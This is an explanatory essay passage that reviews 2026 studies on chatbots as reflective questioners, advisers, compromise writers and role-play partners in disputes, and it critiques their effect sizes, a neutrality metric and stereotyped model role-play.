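A chatbot can ask questions instead of giving its own view. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested this approach in a randomised experiment with 400 people. In the treatment group, a language model explained three parts of intellectual humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views and being willing to revise beliefs. It then had people apply these ideas to examples, judge situations and come up with new ones from their own lives, while it questioned their assumptions. The control group had a conversation of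 similar length with the model about an unrelated topic.

Participants rated their own humility on six items before the conversation, just after it and 14 days later. Right after the conversation, scores had risen by 0.26 points on a 7-point scale in the treatment group and 0.07 in the control group. The difference of 0.19 points was just as large after two weeks, when 346 people answered again. By the researchers' criterion for a change too big to be measurement error, 14.5 per cent of the treatment group improved immediately, compared with 4.5 per cent of the control group.

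Mahjabin and Baten call the gain in humility moderate (*g* = 0.46 at first and 0.41 at follow-up). They seem to have divided the gain by the standard deviation of people's changes in humility. The gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's initial humility scores, which most researchers would call small.

Retaking the test or talking to an AI cannot alone explain the rise in scores, because the control group did both. But participants may have learned which answers the researchers wanted, since the treatment taught them that humility is good and the control conversation did not. They could still have remembered that lesson two weeks later. The researchers did not score how participants reasoned about a quarrel or question the people they quarrelled with. The experiment therefore shows a lasting change in how people describe themselves, which may or may not reflect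 better judgment.

People can rate advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they were advised by an AI, a person or no one. The AI and human advisers suggested almost the same amounts (£36.70 and £35.90), so the comparison with no advice is a better test of whether advice changed donations. Giving money is different from settling a quarrel, so the result may not apply to advice about conflict. By contrast, the partisan chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues did change feelings, for a short time.

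### Writing compromises

Models can also mediate between two people instead of advising one. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine (2024), which wrote statements that people with different opinions could agree on. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* as evidence that models can reduce polarisation and often write clearer and more inclusive statements than human mediators.

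They point out that agreeing on a statement is not the same as reaching a compromise. Anna and Tom could both endorse "Mum should be safe and happy" and still disagree about the care home. A compromise has to propose something that leaves both of them better off than no deal.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write compromises for 2,400 pairs of views about public places. In one example, one person loves their close-knit neighbourhood and another feels unsafe in a local park after dark. Security cameras would address only the second view. A better suggestion was for neighbours to take turns hosting evening activities in the park, which would use the community ties to make it safer.

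Simply asking a model for a compromise often produced a proposal that favoured one side. Having the model grade its own drafts hardly improved them. In the best method, a separate program estimated how closely each draft matched each view in emotional content, and the model used these scores to try again. In a study with 50 people, participants found the compromises written this way the most acceptable.

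The program's measure of neutrality is

imbalance = |match with view A − match with view B|

A draft that matches both views at 0.2 has an imbalance of 0, the best possible score. One that matches them at 0.9 and 0.7 has a worse score of 0.2, although it suits both people better. The measure also doesn't account for who is right. If Tom were taking their mother's savings, a neutral draft would presumably let him keep some. The ratings show that models can write compromises that look acceptable to readers, but they don't show that people in a dispute would accept or keep to them.

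### Simulating the other person

Anna might want to rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot that plays Tom. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like people in a dispute. They used 248 conversations in which people role-played a buyer and a seller arguing over a refund, negative reviews and an apology. The buyer had ordered a jersey online for a sick nephew. The researchers then had pairs of models play the same roles with personality profiles drawn from the human data, 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

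The models exaggerated the influence of personality on negotiation results. None of the five personality traits significantly predicted how well people did, but in all three models, more agreeable characters got worse deals. People who scored high on emotional instability were less likely to accept an offer, a link that GPT-4o mini and Claude did not show.

A model told to be "very agreeable" may act out a stereotype, while a real agreeable person can still insist on a refund. If Anna asked a chatbot to play Tom and described him as selfish, it would probably play a selfish man, and the rehearsal would confirm what she already believed. She could still use it to practise saying something hard without shouting, but she would have to ask Tom himself to learn what he would accept.
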